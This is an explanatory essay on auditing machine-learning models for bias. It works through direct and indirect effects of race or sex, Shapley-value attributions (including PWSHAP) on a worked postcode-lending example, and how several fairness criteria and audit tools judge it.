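The court gave the example of an employer who ranks all staff once a year, then keeps white workers who rank in the top half but only those black workers who rank in the top quarter. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same ranking would keep. This is a direct effect of race, because the ranking stays the same and only race changes. The effect depends on the ranking at which the workers are compared. There is none at the 90th percentile, where both would keep their jobs, or at the 40th, where both would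 lose them.

Pearl uses the court's question to guide his definition of the natural direct effect of sex on hiring. With men as the reference group, this effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if employers still treated them as men, but they had qualifications like those of women. Pearl notes that hiring discrimination lawsuits are not about this indirect effect.

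The Seventh Circuit still uses this test. In *Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health* (2026), it ruled against a Black analyst who had sued over pay and promotion. Her evidence might have persuaded a jury that the company's reasons were mistaken, but not that they were lies to hide discrimination. Courts have to rely on such evidence because nobody can rerun a past promotion with a different candidate. With a trained model, an auditor can change the race field in an applicant's row and run the model again.

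### A lending model that ignores the group

Redlining is the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, historically those where racial minorities lived. A model that uses postcodes can have the same effect without using race. Asking the court's question would not reveal this, because changing an applicant's race but not their postcode does not change the prediction.

Suppose a lender rates each postcode as high or low. Its model gives applicants from high-rated postcodes an 80% chance of approval and those from low-rated postcodes a 40% chance, regardless of group. Groups A and B are equally large, and 75% of group A and 25% of group B live in high-rated postcodes. The approval rate is therefore 70% for group A, 50% for group B and 60% overall.

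Consider an applicant from group B in a low-rated postcode, whose chance of approval is 40%. With the marginal rule, fixing the group leaves the expected prediction at 60%, so group scores exactly 0 and postcode gets the whole −20 points. With the conditional rule, fixing the group lowers the expected prediction to 50%, and the score for group is

½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (40 − 40) = −5

Postcode gets the other −15. The effect of group depends on why the groups live in different places. Group membership may affect where people can live, for example because landlords discriminate. Or a third factor may affect both, as when a family's region of origin influences its religion and its choice of neighborhood.

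| Percentage points | Group affects postcode | A third factor affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal score for group | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional score for group | −5 | −5 |
| Causal Shapley value for group | −5 | 0 |
| Direct effect of B instead of A | 0 | 0 |
| Average total effect of B instead of A | −20 | 0 |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 | 20 |

If the marginal score for group is zero for every applicant, the auditor has found no sign of direct use. Switching the group field in each row would check this, since the score is an average and can be zero when effects cancel. But the auditor cannot conclude that the groups fare equally well, because marginal scores leave out indirect effects.

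The conditional score of −5 is a reason to look for a proxy among the inputs, but it is not evidence that the model uses group membership or that membership has any effect. The score also understates the 20-point gap in approval rates, since it is +5 for members of group A and −5 for members of group B, a difference of 10 points.

The auditor needs evidence for the first column of the table before saying that belonging to group B lowers the chance of approval by 20 points. If the second column applies, the auditor can still report that the model approves fewer people from group B because more of them live in low-rated postcodes. The lender may have to justify that difference whatever its cause.

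### Audits with SHAP

*FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports this pattern in US census data on income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favorable predictions at 56% of the other's rate. *FairLint-DL* attributes the difference to proxies. This is plausible, but the tool trains its own network instead of examining the user's model, so its results may not apply to that model.

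Average importance can also make direct use look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of applicants belong to group B and the model lowers their scores by 10 points for that reason alone. The marginal score for group is then −9 for members of group B and +1 for everyone else. Its average absolute value is 1.8 points, although the direct effect is 10 points.

The reference value matters here too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares candidates with the group that has the higher success rate instead of with the average candidate. In the 10-point penalty example, this gives −10 for group B and 0 for everyone else, which answers the court's question directly. The paper's own argument for the choice is weaker. It warns that comparison with the average could show a shift for a decision that used no protected information. But if a model ignores an input, replacing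 that input with any value, including the average, does not change the prediction.

Scores for proxies can also change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if a proxy such as postcode is strongly correlated with an ordinary feature such as income, and the two are about equally important, an audit of a single model flags the proxy only about half the time. Postcode might be the third most important feature after one training run and the eighth after another. The paper proposes training many models and combining their scores.

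This is good advice for auditing a lender's training method, but less suitable for auditing the one model the lender uses. If that model relies on postcode, that reliance affects real applicants, even if another training run would have produced a model that relies on income.

### Fairness criteria as kinds of irrelevance

Fairness researchers have proposed many criteria for models. Raskutti and colleagues describe each as a requirement that something be irrelevant, and the criteria differ in the kind of irrelevance they require. Applied to the lending model, they give different verdicts:

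| Criterion | Requirement | Lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | predictions are independent of group | fails, with rates of 70% and 50% |
| Equalized odds | predictions are independent of group among people with the same true outcome | passes if postcode predicts repayment perfectly, fails if it is unrelated to repayment within each group |
| Individual fairness | changing a person's group alone does not change the prediction | passes |
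| Counterfactual fairness | setting the group by intervention does not change the distribution of predictions | fails if group affects postcode, passes if a third factor affects both |
| Proxy fairness | no feature carries information about group that the other features lack | fails, because postcode does |

Equality of opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds, considers only people with a favorable true outcome, such as those who would repay.

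Individual fairness, as defined here, is closest to the court's question. The usual informal version is broader and says that similar people should receive similar predictions. Two equally reliable borrowers on opposite sides of a postcode boundary are similar in most respects, but the lending model gives one of them twice the other's chance of approval.

Counterfactual fairness covers indirect effects as well as direct ones, but the version in the table compares whole distributions. A model could satisfy that version even if belonging to group B helped some people and harmed an equal number of others.

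The proxy criterion tests features without reference to the model, so a postcode column fails it even if the model never uses postcode. But if the data contain the same postcode column twice, both columns pass, because neither adds information beyond the other. An auditor who removed only the features that failed would then keep both.

Auditors can also use Shapley values to break down a disparity between groups rather than a single prediction. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) treats the groups as the players, then adds a second step that attributes any disparity to individual features. An auditor can use this to choose which inputs to examine, but still needs the causal graph to determine whether a disparity attributed to postcode is an effect of group membership.

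### PWSHAP

Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, divide the conditional Shapley value of one binary feature, such as sex, by path. Let T be this feature, with values 0 and 1, and let S be a set of other features fixed at their actual values. The first step is to compare the expected predictions for the two values of T:

Ψ(S) = E[f | T = 1, x_S] − E[f | T = 0, x_S]

When T joins S, its contribution to the conditional Shapley value is

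[ t − P(T = 1 | x_S) ] × Ψ(S)

where t is the person's actual value of T. The formula holds because the expected prediction before T is known is a weighted average of the predictions for T = 1 and T = 0. The bracket measures how far the person's actual value is from what the features in S would lead one to expect. Dividing each contribution by its bracket gives Ψ(S).

The effect along the path through a feature C is then Ψ with all other features fixed, minus Ψ with all of them fixed except C. In the lending example, let T = 1 stand for group B. With nothing else fixed, Ψ = 50 − 70 = −20. With postcode fixed, Ψ = 40 − 40 = 0. The path-wise effect through postcode is therefore

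0 − (−20) = +20

Group B's postcodes lower its approval rate by 20 points, so a reader would expect the opposite sign. Fixing a mediator blocks the path through it, as in a controlled direct effect, so the subtraction removes the indirect effect instead of isolating it. Ter-Minassian and colleagues instead regard fixing a feature as activating the path through it. The sign also reverses in their college admissions example, where the path through the choice of department contributes −0.6 times the department's coefficient to the total effect of sex, but +0.6 times that coefficient to the path-wise effect.

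The path-wise effect also includes interactions. In the admissions example, sex does not affect exam results, but exam results can matter more for one sex than for the other. A student whose result differs from the average then gets a non-zero path-wise effect through exam results, although these effects average to zero over all students. A non-zero value for one person therefore does not show that a feature is a mediator.

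PWSHAP uses only which features are connected in the causal graph, not the direction of the arrows. In the lending example, its result is +20 whether group affects postcode or a third factor affects both. Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider this a strength, because experts with different causal beliefs can interpret the same numbers. But an auditor has to know the direction from another source before calling the result an effect of group membership.

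They tested the method on simulated admissions data, with 25 datasets of 200 students for each scenario. The table gives the size of the average effect of sex over the test cases, in standard deviations of the outcome:

| Actual mediators | PWSHAP, through exam results | PWSHAP, through department | Causal Shapley values, indirect part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Department | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
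| Both | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

PWSHAP correctly identified the mediators. The table shows only absolute values, so the reversed sign is not visible. It also puts causal Shapley values at a disadvantage, because their indirect part is positive for one sex and negative for the other, and so nearly cancels when averaged over everyone, however strong the mediation is.

Another test used a model that discriminates on realistic rows but not on unrealistic ones, so marginal scores can miss the discrimination. Conditional scores and PWSHAP gave similar results for this model and an openly unfair one. However, the path-wise effect for the unfair model did not match its theoretical value. Ter-Minassian and colleagues suspect errors in estimating the conditional distributions, combined with division by small numbers. In this simulation, department predicted gender 99% of the time, so the bracket in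 the formula was close to zero. Near-perfect proxies are the ones auditors most need to find, and any of them would cause the same difficulty.

In the census data, the model gave a white, divorced 38-year-old in a managerial job a 53% chance of a high income, about 30 percentage points above average. PWSHAP put the overall effect of being white on this prediction at −0.005, the path through capital gains at 0.077 and the path through marital status at 0.361. Both parts of the causal Shapley value were close to zero.

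Ter-Minassian and colleagues conclude that the effect of race through marital status is predominant. The figure of 0.361 means that the estimated difference between white and non-white people rises by 36 points when marital status is fixed along with the other features. This could happen even if race had no effect on marital status, because race could affect the model's predictions more for divorced people, so the figure alone is not evidence that race acts through marital status.

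A similar problem arises in their data on German loans. For one male applicant, the path from gender through the loan amount had a value of −0.18. They interpret this as a disadvantage from requesting a large loan, but without interactions, the reversed sign would make it an advantage.

### Whether an effect through qualifications is unfair

If sex affects hiring only through qualifications, Pearl's account of the law implies that the employer has not discriminated. Ter-Minassian and colleagues likewise call the effect of sex on admission fair when it arises because some applicants choose more competitive departments. They interpret a direct effect as an admissions officer's prejudice. A practical argument for allowing such indirect effects is that a model required to give equal results to groups with different qualifications may have to ignore information relevant to the job.

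Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets a stricter standard called equal treatment, under which a model's logic must not depend on group membership directly or indirectly. One reason for such a standard is that a credit model can learn the effects of past redlining from its training data and deny loans to reliable applicants. Qualifications can also carry earlier discrimination forward. If a supervisor's ratings are biased, a test that holds them fixed treats their effect as legitimate. In the Wilson case, the court took the supervisor's ranking as given because the analyst had not challenged its truth.

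Ferrara describes two tools that treat indirect effects differently. One, the Equal Treatment Inspector, uses the Shapley values of people's features to predict their group. In the lending example, postcode has a Shapley value of −20 for people in low-rated postcodes and +20 for the rest, so the inspector could predict the group correctly 75% of the time, although the Shapley value of group is always zero. But it would be equally accurate if the feature were a relevant qualification instead of a postcode.

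The other tool, CONDOR, tests whether a ranking still depends on the group after accounting for task-relevant features. The lending model passes if the auditor counts postcode as task-relevant; otherwise, the 20-point gap remains and the model fails.

Neither tool can be used to determine which features are legitimate. Postcode might predict repayment because of local house prices, or only because of who lives there, and people can disagree about whether even the first reason is acceptable. An auditor can help by reporting the effect along each route separately, so that people can debate particular routes rather than a single score for race or sex.

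### Whether anyone can change a person's race or sex

Measuring the direct effect of race or sex does not require changing the person. In Pearl's wording, an employer can treat a man's application as though it came from a woman, which changes what the employer responds to but not the applicant. With a trained model, the auditor only has to edit the field for race or sex. For direct effects, this is a reply to people who object that such effects are meaningless because nobody can set a person's race or sex by intervention.

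Pearl describes the indirect effect in a similar way, as the result of training men to have the same range of qualifications as women. In the lending example, giving members of group A the postcodes of group B would lower group A's approval rate from 70% to 50% without changing anyone's group.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. The approval rate would fall by 20 points even if a third factor had caused the difference in postcodes, so the calculation measures the effect of the postcode difference on approvals. To call the result an effect of group membership, the auditor also has to explain how group membership affects where people live, and from what point in their lives. Changing how landlords perceive an adult's race might affect only that person's next address, while being a different race from birth could also have changed their schooling, income and family home.
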